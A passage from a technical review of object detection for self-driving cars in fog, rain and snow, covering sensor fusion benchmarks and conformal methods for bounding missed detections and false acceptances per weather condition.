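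Fog droplets, snowflakes and the spray behind a lorry also reflect the pulses, which creates points where there is no solid object. Many lidars record more than one echo per pulse, so software can often discard a snowflake's echo and keep the car's. Mirza and colleagues cite a test in which falling snow had very little effect beyond 10 metres. Snow that builds up on the sensor's cover is worse. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) shows a K-Radar scene in which it blocked the lidar's forward view while there were vehicles ahead.

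### Radar, thermal cameras and gated cameras

Automotive radar uses waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog barely weakens them. Heavy rain weakens them somewhat because large raindrops are close to 4 mm wide. Radar also directly measures how fast an object is approaching.

Radar's long waves make its images coarse. An antenna 10 cm wide can separate directions about 2° apart, which is nearly 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres, so a pedestrian beside a parked car may merge with it. Radar waves can also bounce off a barrier and produce an echo where nothing stands. Recent "4D" radars measure height as well as distance, direction and speed, but the bounding boxes detectors draw from their data still fit loosely. On K-Radar, a radar detector's AP for cars in normal weather fell from 40.7 to 13.2 when Paek and Kong raised the required overlap between predicted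 and true boxes from 0.3 to 0.5, while the lidar detector's fell from 73.0 to 38.5.

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm objects emit, so a pedestrian stands out on an unlit road even without headlights. The contrast shrinks when the road is about as warm as the person. Ordinary glass blocks this radiation, so the camera must sit outside the windscreen or behind a special window.

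A gated camera sends out a flash of infrared light and opens its shutter only when reflections from a chosen distance arrive. To photograph everything between 50 and 100 metres away, it opens the shutter a third of a microsecond after the flash and closes it a third of a microsecond later. Light that nearby fog scatters back arrives before the shutter opens. Both kinds of camera add cost, and neither is standard on production cars.

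### Early, feature-level and late fusion

Sensor fusion combines the data from several sensors, and engineers can do it at three stages:

- Early fusion combines the measurements themselves, for example by giving each lidar point the colour of the matching image pixel.
- Feature-level fusion first runs each sensor's data through its own network, then combines the networks' internal descriptions, usually on a grid that represents the road from above.
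- Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor and merges the lists of boxes.

Late fusion merges detections that each sensor makes separately, so the lidar's detections are unaffected if the camera fails. But a cyclist who is faint in both sensors may fall below both confidence thresholds and be missed. Early or feature-level fusion combines the sensors' data before detection and could add the two weak signals together, but a fault in one sensor can then corrupt the combined data.

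A feature-level detector learns from its training data how much weight to give each sensor's features. If every training image was clear, the detector did not learn to lower the weight of camera features when they are uninformative. When wet snow covers the lens, the camera features represent the snow, but the detector still combines them with good lidar features as before.

### Results by weather and sensor

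Paek and Kong designed availability-aware sensor fusion (ASF) to avoid this. ASF divides the road ahead into small patches and converts each sensor's features for a patch into a common format. It then gives the most weight to the sensors whose features look usable there. The network trains on all seven combinations of one, two or three sensors, so it also learns to work when some are missing.

The test used K-Radar, a dataset of 58 drives recorded with a camera, lidar and 4D radar in weather up to heavy snow. The table gives the average precision (AP) for cars, where a detection counts as a match if its three-dimensional overlap with the labelled car is at least 0.3. Every row uses the same trained network.

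| Sensors | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 40.7 | 84.4 | 41.0 | 45.9 | 56.5 |
| Lidar | 73.0 | 92.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 54.5 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.7 | 95.5 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 78.8 | 93.7 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 65.8 |

Scores can be compared safely only within a column, because each kind of weather was recorded on different roads. Radar scored twice as high in fog as in normal weather, which must be because the fog scenes were easier. In heavy snow, adding radar to lidar raised AP by 11 points, compared with about 5 in normal weather.

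The camera made little difference. Simulated damage to the camera cut the overall score from 79.3 to 77.6, while damage to the lidar cut it to 58.9. On its own, the camera scored only 14.9 even in normal weather. Paek and Kong acknowledge that their camera network was weak. They trained it only on normal and overcast scenes, with a single forward view.

The choice of fusion method mattered more than the camera did. On a narrower strip of road and with a stricter overlap of 0.5, ASF scored 66.7 in heavy snow using only lidar and radar, while L4DR, another recent method, scored 37.0. These results cover only cars, buses and trucks. Pedestrians reflect radar much more weakly than vehicles do, so radar may help less with them.

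### When a degraded sensor makes detection worse

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, took a feature-level detector trained on clean nuScenes data and degraded one sensor at a time. To imitate a dirty lens, they blurred parts of the camera images, using the shapes of real dirt. This cut mAP from 35.6 to 20.9 for the camera alone, but only from 68.5 to 65.7 for camera and lidar together. For the lidar, they removed points at random:

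| Lidar points removed | mAP, lidar alone | mAP, lidar and clean camera |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

The fused detector performed well with a dirty camera because it relied mainly on the lidar. With 90% of the lidar points removed, it still outperformed either sensor alone. Real fog would probably do more harm than this test suggests, because fog first removes echoes from distant and dark objects and adds false ones close to the car. Kumar and colleagues also never degraded both sensors together, as a storm might.

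In other experiments, the camera made detection worse. Mirza and colleagues tested AVOD, an older camera-lidar detector, on A\*3D. Without the camera, its mAP rose from 55.0 to 56.7 by day and from 58.6 to 60.1 at night. Without the lidar, its mAP fell to zero, probably because AVOD uses lidar data to propose where objects might be.

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, measured the effect of real snow, rain and fog on the lens. They sorted K-Radar's drives by whether the camera image was clear, partly covered or so fully covered that no object was visible. They then added a camera to two existing lidar-radar detectors, L4DR and 3D-LRF. The table gives the AP for cars, with the overlap measured from above:

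| Detector | Clear image | Partly covered | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, no camera | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, camera added | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| L4DR, camera and reliability map | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, no camera | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF, camera added | 69.8 | 68.8 | 25.4 |
| 3D-LRF, camera and reliability map | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

When the camera image was fully covered, 3-D-LRF scored a third lower with the camera than without it. Training in bad weather did not prevent this drop, even though K-Radar's training data includes such images.

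Park and colleagues' remedy, the reliability map, estimates how far each part of the image can be used. They trained it by comparing camera features with lidar and radar features from the same spot, using images they had labelled as clear or fully covered. The detector then scales the camera features $F$ by the estimated reliability $R$, a number from 0 to 1:

$$F' = F\,(0.2+0.8R)$$

Useless parts of the image keep a fifth of their normal influence. This weighting kept the benefit of a partly clear image and removed nearly all the harm from a covered one. Without the labels, the network had to learn reliability only from its detection errors, and L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4, below the 77.5 it reached with no camera. *SARFusion* (2026) takes a related approach, choosing a camera, lidar or combined path for each object.

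### How independent are the failures in heavy snow?

If a lidar missed 20% of cars and a radar missed 40%, and the misses were independent, both would miss the same car only 8% of the time. This is the main reason to add sensors, but the benefit shrinks the more often the same cars are hard for both to detect.

Paek and Kong's results allow a rough check of whether lidar and radar miss the same cars. If AP were recall, which it is not, lidar would miss 45.5% of cars in heavy snow and radar would miss 43.5%. The combined score would be about 80 if the misses were independent, and 56.5, the same as radar alone, if they overlapped completely. The actual score was 65.4, closer to complete overlap.

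Snow may not be the reason, because the actual score in normal weather, 77.7, is also closer to the figure calculated for complete overlap (73) than to the one for independent misses (84). Distant cars and cars behind other vehicles are hard for every sensor to detect in any weather. An imperfect fusion method would also lower the combined score.

The L4DR and 3D-LRF results in Park and colleagues' table bear more directly on weather. Both detectors use lidar and radar without the camera, yet both did much worse on drives where weather had covered the camera's lens. L4DR's score fell from 77.0 to 59.0, and 3D-LRF's fell from 68.8 to 38.8. Lidar-radar detection therefore tended to be worse when the camera failed. Only nine drives had fully covered images, and their roads and traffic may also have made detection harder, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

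The true overlap may be larger than either study suggests. Paek and Kong note that annotators often use lidar to place the labels. If snow hides a car from both the lidar and the camera, the car may have no label, and the test would not count it as a shared miss.

Spray could be an even harder case, because one lorry's wake can wet the camera and lidar together and fill the space ahead with false echoes. Neither K-Radar study reports spray separately. Heaters and wipers on each sensor would help against both snow and spray by clearing the build-up that affects both sensors.

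### Training on real and artificial bad weather

Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues, in *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, compared training remedies for a single camera. They trained eleven versions of YOLOv5 on BDD100K to find vehicles and people, then tested them on DAWN's bad-weather photographs and a separate set of clear ones. Every version in this table also had ordinary image changes during training, such as shifted colours, blur and blends of two images:

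| Images added to the clear ones | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Mean of fog, rain and snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.482 | 0.519 | 0.506 | 0.487 | 0.504 |
| Real fog, rain and snow | 0.484 | 0.523 | 0.474 | 0.509 | 0.502 |
| Weather from formulas | 0.483 | 0.515 | 0.507 | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Weather from CycleGAN | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.495 | 0.488 | 0.497 |
| Weather from style transfer | 0.480 | 0.521 | 0.512 | 0.498 | 0.510 |

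Real bad-weather images worked best in fog and snow, but in rain they lowered the score by three points. Style transfer, which repaints a clear photograph with the textures of a bad-weather one, had the best average across the three conditions, although Gupta and colleagues conclude that real images worked best.

Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, since the team trained each version only once and DAWN is a small test set. BDD100K's loosely applied "rainy" label may also have made its rain images less useful for training.

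None of the remedies noticeably harmed detection in clear weather, where all five scores were within half a point of one another. The ordinary image changes helped more than any of the weather images. Without those changes, the version trained only on clear images averaged 0.485 in bad weather instead of 0.504.

Gupta and colleagues also checked by hand that the labels still fitted their synthetic images. They started with 1,500 clear photographs and kept about 1,000 images for each kind of weather and method.

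Domain adaptation trains a detector using unlabelled bad-weather images. In one version, the detector trains on labelled clear images while a second network is trained to classify images as clear or foggy from the detector's features. The detector is also trained to make the second network fail, which pushes it towards features that are similar in both conditions. Another version, self-training, runs the detector on foggy images and uses its most confident boxes as labels for the next round of training.

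Self-training and matching features across weather both avoid the cost of labelling, but both have a weakness that affects safety. In self-training, a pedestrian the detector misses gets no label, so the next round trains the detector to treat the pedestrian as background. Feature matching can't help either if the foggy image contains no trace of the pedestrian. Real labels from a second sensor, such as a lidar that recorded the same street at night, would be safer.

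### Restoring the image before detection

Gupta and colleagues also ran 17 published programs that remove fog, rain or snow, then applied a detector trained on clear images to the results:

| Condition | mAP, original image | mAP, restored images | Programs that raised mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.506 | 0.273–0.508 | 1 of 6 |
| Rain | 0.478 | 0.432–0.473 | 0 of 7 |
| Snow | 0.472 | 0.450–0.477 | 1 of 4 |

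The two gains were 0.2 and 0.5 points. Many restored photographs looked clearer, but as with the simulated fog described earlier, better-looking images did not reliably improve detection. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the programs add no information that helps a detector and may add noise.

These scores may slightly understate the benefit of restoration. One rain-removal program, SPANet, lowered mAP from 0.478 to 0.473 but raised recall from 0.735 to 0.801 at almost the same precision, so a vehicle using the same detection threshold would have missed fewer objects. Training the restoration program and the detector together might improve results further, because the program would learn to preserve the information the detector uses.

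### The argument over camera-only driving

Tesla has dropped radar and fits no lidar to its production models. Elon Musk argued in 2022 that general self-driving has to rely on cameras and neural networks. In 2025, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*, he claimed that lidar and radar can reduce safety because their data conflict with the cameras'.

Engineers have to align extra sensors precisely, because a small error attaches a lidar point to the wrong pixel. Park and colleagues gained up to 2 points of AP just by allowing for such errors. Adding a camera also slowed their L4DR from 5.4 to about 4.2 frames a second on a desktop graphics card.

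Their results support Musk's general point that badly combined sensors can be worse than fewer sensors. But the harm came from the camera, and a reliability map largely prevented it. A run-time monitor can also use conflict between sensors to flag a missed object.

The other argument for using only cameras is that people drive by sight. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts this as proof that camera-only driving is possible. In TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, he calls cameras reasonable for a driver-assistance product, or for roughly matching a human driver, but argues that their safety stops improving too early. The number of pedestrians killed at night suggests that human performance is a low standard in the dark. A car's camera may not meet even that standard, because it can't move to see around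 dirt on the windscreen as a driver can.

Dolgov also describes a Waymo car that drove itself back to its depot with the help of its other sensors after a tree branch caught in its wipers and blocked a camera. Lidar and radar help in such a case because the branch leaves the other sensors clear, but a snowstorm that covers all the sensors is a harder test.

Crash rates don't yet isolate the effect of the sensors. TechRadar cites figures from the news site Electrek that put Tesla's robotaxis at three times the human crash rate and Waymo's far below it. But the fleets differ in software, cities and experience as well as sensors. Tesla has driven about 380,000 driverless miles and Waymo about 220 million. More sensors also don't prevent every collision with a small, dark animal. DonanımHaber notes that a Waymo car has also run over a cat.

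## Can the share of missed objects be bounded for each weather condition?

Better sensors and broader training can reduce misses, but an engineer still needs to know how many will remain. Conformal risk control sets a trained detector's confidence threshold so that, on average, the share of missed objects stays within a chosen limit. It doesn't require retraining the detector or access to its internals. However, it adds false alarms, which can exceed 100 per image at night.

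### From a miss budget to a threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed the method for any model that produces scores. To apply it to a detector, an engineer needs $n$ labelled images that the detector did not train on. For each image $i$ and each threshold $\tau$, the loss is the miss fraction in that image:

$$L_i(\tau)=\frac{\text{objects in image } i \text{ with no matching box scored } \tau \text{ or higher}}{\text{all objects in image } i}$$

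Let $R(\tau)$ be the average of these losses over the $n$ images, and $\alpha$ the budget. The engineer picks the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

A hypothetical case shows why this works. If the engineer had the labels for the car's next image, she could average all $n+1$ losses and find the highest threshold, $\tau^*$, at which the average is at most $\alpha$. If the images are exchangeable, the new image is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at $\tau^*$ equals that average and is therefore no more than $\alpha$.

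In reality she doesn't know the new image's loss, but it can't be more than 1. She therefore assumes the worst and uses 1 in its place:

$$\frac{L_1(\tau)+\dots+L_n(\tau)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

This is the same rule as before. Under the pessimistic assumption, the threshold can be lower than $\tau^*$ but never higher. A lower threshold keeps every box that a higher one keeps, so it can't miss more objects, and the expected miss fraction in the new image is at most $\alpha$.

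Solving the rule for $R$ gives the largest miss fraction the engineer may observe on her own images:

$$R(\tau)\le\alpha-\frac{1-\alpha}{n}$$

With 100 images and a budget of 0.2, the limit is 0.192. If the detector missed 0.198 at a threshold of 0.14 and 0.190 at 0.13 (invented numbers), she would have to choose 0.13, although 0.14 also kept misses below 20% on her images. The limit for other cases is:

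| Calibration images | Budget 20% | Budget 5% | Budget 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0% | impossible | impossible |
| 50 | 18.4% | 3.1% | impossible |
| 100 | 19.2% | 4.05% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 19.9% | 4.9% | 0.9% |

A 1% limit on the share of missed objects requires at least 99 images, even if the detector misses nothing in them, because the assumed loss of 1 adds $1/(n+1)$ to the total, where $n$ is the number of images.

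The rule is not very conservative. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for independent images and scores without ties, the expected loss is also at least $\alpha-2/(n+1)$. With 100 images and a 20% limit, the expected loss is therefore between about 18% and 20%.

The proof requires that lowering the threshold never increases misses. Precision can rise or fall as the threshold drops, and an error measure that behaves this way can exceed the rule's limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to such errors and to choosing several settings at once.

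### An average over images and calibrations

The bound gives every image the same weight, however many objects it contains. Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024) also weight lung scans equally in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, because tuning to the overall share of nodules found can hide poor results for patients with a few difficult nodules. Similarly, the overall share of objects found in road images could hide a failure to detect a lone pedestrian on a dark road.

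Counting the miss fraction as zero for images without objects weakens the bound. If half of the engineer's images show empty roads, a 20% limit on the average miss fraction allows the detector to miss 40% of objects in the other half.

A limit on the average also allows a detector to fail completely on some images. For example, a detector that misses nothing in 80 foggy images and everything in the next 20 meets a 20% limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to limit the share of images with many misses instead. The engineer could set the loss to 1 if the detector misses more than half of the objects in an image, and to 0 otherwise. With 100 images and a 5% limit, she could then accept at most four images with a loss of 1, since $(4+1)/101$ is just under 0.05.

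The guarantee also holds only on average over the random choice of calibration images. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on a model that marks the pixels of gut polyps, with a 10% limit on missed pixels and 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, although some of that spread comes from the limited number of test images. A manufacturer that calibrates once can't tell whether its threshold will keep misses within the limit. Other methods keep the loss within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but Hulsman and colleagues note that these methods need considerably more data to give equally useful results.

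### Guarantees that leave out missed objects

Many conformal methods for detectors give guarantees about the boxes but not about missed objects. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, add a margin to each box so that the box contains the real object with a chosen probability. They state that this holds only for objects the detector has found. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, give the same warning about the box margins they calculate for railway signals.

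Suppose 100 pedestrians are in view and a detector finds 60. If the enlarged boxes contain 54 of those 60, a 90% guarantee is met, but the car has no box for the 40 pedestrians the detector missed. In thick fog the guarantee might become easier to meet, because the pedestrians the detector finds are mostly close and clear.

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, deal with this by calibrating the confidence threshold first. Their method, SeqCRC, has two steps:

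1. Choose a threshold that keeps enough boxes.
2. For the boxes that remain, choose a margin to add around each one and, separately, a rule for listing its possible classes, such as "pedestrian or cyclist".

The engineer sets the threshold first because it determines which boxes there are to correct. Both steps use the same images, which complicates the proof, so SeqCRC calculates two thresholds. The vehicle uses the lower one, calculated with an assumed loss of 1 for the unseen image. The engineer calibrates the margins at the slightly higher one, calculated with an assumed loss of 0. Margins that are wide enough for this shorter list of boxes are also wide enough for the vehicle's longer list, provided that extra boxes never increase the loss. Sometimes they do, so SeqCRC replaces the loss with a slightly larger one that never increases as boxes are added.

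The two main versions of the first step only count boxes. If an image contains ten pedestrians and the detector keeps eight boxes, the milder version gives a loss of 0.2 and the stricter one a loss of 1. Ten boxes around parked cars would give a loss of zero in both. The second step partly corrects this by pairing every real object with its nearest box, so a missed pedestrian can widen the margins of all the boxes. But if an enlarged box covers both a car and a pedestrian, the planner still receives no indication that a pedestrian is there.

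Andéol and colleagues tested SeqCRC on everyday COCO photographs, using 2,500 for calibration and 2,500 for testing. With a first-step budget of 2%, DETR kept an average of 18.9 boxes per image under the milder version of the method and 26.4 under the stricter one. Losses stayed at or close to their budgets, but many combinations of settings produced useless output, including boxes as large as the image.

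Taylor and colleagues repeated four of the experiments with YOLOv8x. They kept almost the same number of boxes (11.5 per image in one case, compared with the published 11.7) but needed much smaller margins. In one configuration, their boxes grew by a factor of 1.24, compared with 4.54 in the original. They think the original software misplaced YOLO's boxes when it processed several images together. When they processed images in batches of eight in a small test, the factor rose to 4.70. If they are right, the guarantee held for badly misplaced boxes because the method made each box more than four times as wide and tall. Meeting the budget therefore doesn't show that the boxes are useful.

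### How a pooled figure hides a bad night

Suppose a detector misses 10% of objects in the 90% of driving that happens by day, and 35% at night. The pooled figure is

$$0.9\times 10\%+0.1\times 35\%=12.5\%,$$

which is comfortably within a 20% budget. The detector could miss every object at night and the pooled figure would still be only 19%.

Engineers can bound the share of missed objects for each condition by sorting the calibration images by weather and applying the rule to each group separately. The bound then holds on average within each condition, such as fog or rain, as long as each group has enough images. Timans and colleagues cite a proof that the bound can't be guaranteed for every individual image without assumptions about the data.

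The same problem can occur between classes. In DAWN, only about 6% of the labelled boxes mark people, so a detector that missed all of them and 14% of everything else would miss about 19% of objects overall. Timans and colleagues calibrate each class separately for this reason. Setting a separate limit on missed pedestrians in fog would require enough foggy images with pedestrians, which DAWN probably can't supply.

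### Separate thresholds on DAWN and BDD100K

Taylor and colleagues calibrated YOLOv8x separately for each kind of weather. They used SeqCRC's first step but counted an object as found only if a box of the right broad class (vehicle, two-wheeler or person) overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5. Box counting does not check for such a match. They set the budget for missed objects at 20% and repeated the experiment on 200 random splits of the images into calibration and test halves, keeping near-duplicate images in the same half.

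| Test images | How the team set the threshold | Missed objects | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | Once for all weather | 25.1% | not given |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | Separately for fog, rain, snow and sand | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | On clear days | 28–36% | not given |
| BDD100K, night | Separately for each night group | within the 20% budget | 43–117 |

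With the single DAWN threshold, the detector missed more than the allowed 20% of objects in fog in 98% of the splits. The threshold was tuned to a 20% miss rate over all the images, so the detector probably missed about 18% in the other three kinds of weather, which offset the higher rate in fog.

The separate thresholds performed almost exactly as the formula predicts. The team had 256 usable DAWN images in fog, 243 in sand, 203 in snow and 187 in rain, so half of a group is roughly 93 to 128 images. For calibration halves of that size, the largest permitted miss fraction is 19.1 to 19.4%.

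This confirms that the method works when calibration and test images come from the same collection. It is much weaker evidence that the method will work on a new drive in fog, because random halves of one collection are nearly exchangeable, while successive frames from a new drive are not.

### The price in false alarms

Limiting missed objects to 20% produced a few false alarms per image on DAWN and 43 to 117 per image at night on BDD100K. If the detector found 12 of the 15 objects in a night frame and raised 117 false alarms, fewer than one in ten of its boxes would mark a real object. At ten frames per second, the tracker would receive more than 1,000 false boxes every second.

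A tracker could discard boxes that appear in only one frame, but shadows and reflections can last longer. Nobody has reported how a tracker or planner performs with such a list. Some of the false alarms may be real objects that the annotators couldn't see.

False alarms rise steeply as the score threshold drops because the lowest-scoring boxes are mostly background. A threshold that lets through 117 false alarms must be close to the detector's minimum, where it keeps about 150 boxes per frame, so it can't be lowered much further.

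Hulsman and colleagues found a similar range in lung scans. Their detector found 91% of the nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, with 2.25 false alarms per scan. According to Taylor and colleagues' summary of that study, false alarms rose to 118 per scan on the labels with the least agreement. Clinical systems usually produce between 1 and 4 per scan.

SeqCRC limits missed objects but not false alarms. Andéol and colleagues also tried to control precision, but it rises and falls too unevenly with the threshold for their method to control it. An engineer therefore has to calculate the threshold for the allowed share of missed objects first, and then check whether the vehicle can tolerate the false alarms.

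### When no threshold meets the budget

No threshold can find the 11 to 18% of objects for which Taylor and colleagues' detector produced no matching box. If $m$ is the miss fraction at the lowest threshold, the smallest budget that the rule can certify is

$$\alpha_{\min}=\frac{n\,m+1}{n+1}.$$

With 128 images, this gives 11.7% for $m=0.11$ and 18.6% for $m=0.18$. This detector therefore cannot meet a 10% budget and may only just meet a 20% budget.

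These objects also help explain the false alarms. If 18% of objects have no box, a detector that must find 80% of all objects has to keep nearly 98% of the rest. The last few are the faintest, and their scores are hard to tell from those of background.

The theorem also assumes that every image's loss is within the budget at the lowest threshold. An image whose only pedestrian has no box breaks this assumption, because its loss is 1 at every threshold. One repair is to add a final setting, "do not drive automatically", at which the loss counts as zero. The car would use this setting in any condition where no threshold qualifies. The bound then holds, but in those conditions it holds because the car is not driving itself.

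A better detector would lower $m$. The rule works on any list of scored boxes, so engineers could apply it to a detector that combines camera, lidar and radar and see which budgets become possible in each kind of weather.

### Knowing which weather applies

A car with separate thresholds has to identify the weather to choose between them. The researchers took the weather from the datasets' labels, which a car doesn't have. A clock and a light sensor can identify night, but when Taylor and colleagues tried to recognise the weather from camera images alone, they could not reliably distinguish fog, the condition in which their single threshold failed, from the other conditions.

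They also tried three ways of setting a threshold for each image, using its pixels, the pattern of confidence scores, or the detector's internal features. All three failed tests whose pass criteria the team had fixed in advance.

When the weather is uncertain, a car could use the lowest threshold among the conditions that might apply. Lowering the threshold never increases the number of missed objects, so the limit on the share of missed objects would hold in all of those conditions. However, the car would produce more false alarms in good weather, and if it always allowed for night, its threshold would stay close to the detector's minimum all day.

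### Choosing the price first

Taylor and colleagues propose reversing the procedure. An engineer would first state how many false alarms she would accept to avoid one miss, a number they call $\lambda$. The software then estimates the probability $p$ that each box marks a real object. Keeping the box costs $1-p$ false alarms on average, and dropping it costs $\lambda p$. Keeping it is the cheaper choice when

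$$p\ge\frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=10$, the software keeps any box with at least a 9.1% chance of being real. At $\lambda=100$, it keeps any box above 1%.

Researchers often tune detectors to the highest F1 score, which balances precision and recall equally. In Taylor and colleagues' data, that corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 1.8, as if missing a pedestrian were no worse than two false alarms. The night budget implies accepting far more false alarms per object. With 15 objects in a frame, cutting the miss fraction from 36% to 20% finds 2.4 more of them. If that took 117 extra false alarms, there would be nearly 50 for each additional object found.

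A model trained on BDD100K frames estimates the probabilities from each box's score, size, position and overlap with other boxes, along with 48 values from inside the detector. On other BDD100K frames, its probabilities were accurate on average, with a calibration error of 0.11 percentage points. But in DAWN's fog images, 17% of the boxes with probabilities near the 9.1% cut-off were real. With that cut-off, the software would drop boxes in fog that are worth keeping.

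Using a separate threshold for each kind of weather barely changed the total cost, which was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. This doesn't contradict the DAWN results. A miss budget requires the same miss fraction in every condition even if that raises the total cost, while a fixed $\lambda$ allows more misses where avoiding them would raise it. A fixed $\lambda$ could therefore leave pedestrians at greater risk on dark roads.

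To prevent this, Taylor and colleagues plan to apply conformal risk control to $\lambda$ itself. They would calculate the smallest $\lambda$ that meets the miss budget in each condition, and the car would use the higher of that value and the engineer's own. They have not yet tested this, or reported how the complete method compares in cost with a single tuned threshold, whether recalibration fixes the error in fog, or how the method performs with smaller detectors and lower-resolution images. The planned guarantee would again depend on the car correctly identifying the weather, since each condition would have its own minimum $\lambda$.

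## Does a bound carry over to other conditions, and how much data does it need?

Conformal risk control guarantees a limit on missed objects only if new images are exchangeable with the calibration images. A threshold tuned in clear weather therefore has no guarantee in rain. Engineers have to test it in rain, and a convincing test needs more independent recordings than the best-known public datasets contain.

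*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, by Patel and Jung of Kempten University of Applied Sciences, reports a test of whether a threshold chosen for a lidar detector in one condition meets its limit in another. Patel and Jung searched the literature and found no earlier such test for lidar detection. They limited wrong boxes rather than missed objects, but a limit on missed objects raises the same statistical problem.

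### Learn then Test

Patel and Jung chose their thresholds with a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*. The method keeps the average error $R$ within a limit $\alpha$ with a stated probability:

$$P\bigl(R(\hat\tau)\le\alpha\bigr)\ge 1-\delta$$

With $\alpha=1\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, there is at least a 95% chance that the calibration data lead to a threshold $\hat\tau$ whose true error is 1% or less. Conformal risk control limits the error only on average and, in its basic form, can't control precision, which Learn then Test can. The version that Patel and Jung used has three steps:

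1. List the candidate thresholds in advance, starting with the strictest.
2. For each candidate, assume that its true error is above $\alpha$ and calculate a p-value, which is small if results this good would then be unlikely.
3. Accept candidates in order while the p-value is at most $\delta$, stop at the first failure, and use the last one that passed.

For $n$ independent images with an average error of $\hat R$, the p-value is

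$$p=\min\Bigl\{e^{-n\,h(\min(\hat R,\alpha),\,\alpha)},\; e\,P\bigl(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le\lceil n\hat R\rceil\bigr)\Bigr\},$$

$$h(a,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)$ is the number of failures in $n$ trials that each fail with probability $\alpha$. If the images contain no errors at all, the formula reduces to $p=(1-\alpha)^n$.

If an engineer tested 100 bad thresholds separately at the 5% level, up to five could be expected to pass by chance. If she instead tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, she can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, and the probability of that is at most 5%.

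Angelopoulos and colleagues also applied the method to object detection on COCO photographs, where they controlled three errors at once. They allowed the detector to miss or misclassify up to 50% of objects, which would be far too many for a car.

### Wrong boxes among the accepted ones

Patel and Jung's detector combines four PointPillars networks and keeps a box only if at least three of them contribute to it. The researchers considered only cars. They gave each box two uncertainty scores. One rises when the networks' estimates of the box's position or size diverge, and the other rises when their average confidence falls. The detector rejects any box whose uncertainty is above a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter.

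The error they limited is the false acceptance proportion (FAP):

$$\mathrm{FAP}=\text{average over frames of}\;\frac{\text{accepted boxes that are wrong}}{\text{all accepted boxes}}$$

Suppose ten cars are in view and the software accepts four boxes, one of them wrong. The frame's share of wrong boxes is 25%, and the seven missed cars don't affect it. A frame with no accepted boxes counts as zero, so software that rejected every box would score perfectly. Patel and Jung therefore also report the share of correct boxes that each threshold keeps, and they recommend a separate limit on missed objects.

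To test a threshold in a new condition, they used it there unchanged and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the FAP. The test has three outcomes:

- "applicable", if the whole interval is within the limit;
- "not applicable", if the whole interval is above it;
- "not determined", if the interval includes values on both sides.

A threshold with the outcome "not determined" may be breaking the limit, so an engineer can't treat this outcome as a pass.

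### The results of 240 transfers

Patel and Jung transferred thresholds in both directions between near and far distance on KITTI and on nuScenes, between clear weather and rain on nuScenes, and between the two datasets. Each dataset had its own detector. They set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, along with looser limits of 5% and 10% to find where thresholds would start to qualify. No threshold qualified at 0.1% or 0.01%. Testing the other three limits across eight transfers, two uncertainty scores and five random splits of the data gave 240 outcomes.

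When the team counted every frame as independent, the test decided 168 of the 240 outcomes. At the 1% limit, only the transfer of the box-disagreement threshold from nuScenes to KITTI failed on all five divisions. No transfer between clear weather and rain failed at this limit. At the 10% limit, transfers into far distance and into rain failed on at least four of the five divisions for at least one uncertainty score, while transfers in the opposite directions passed on all five. The five divisions reuse the same frames, so they are not independent confirmations.

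The thresholds that met the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct boxes. Thresholds chosen in the condition where they were used kept only slightly more, a median of at most 33%, so the strict limit seems to have caused most of the loss. On nuScenes, the detector matched only 40% of the labelled cars before it applied any threshold. Keeping 29% of those would leave about 12% of the cars for the planner. One threshold moved from KITTI to nuScenes met the limit by accepting boxes in almost no frames.

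When the team counted each recorded sequence as one independent unit, the test was conclusive for only 5 of the 240 outcomes, all of them passes on nuScenes at the 10% limit.

### How false acceptances rose in rain without a fall in AUROC

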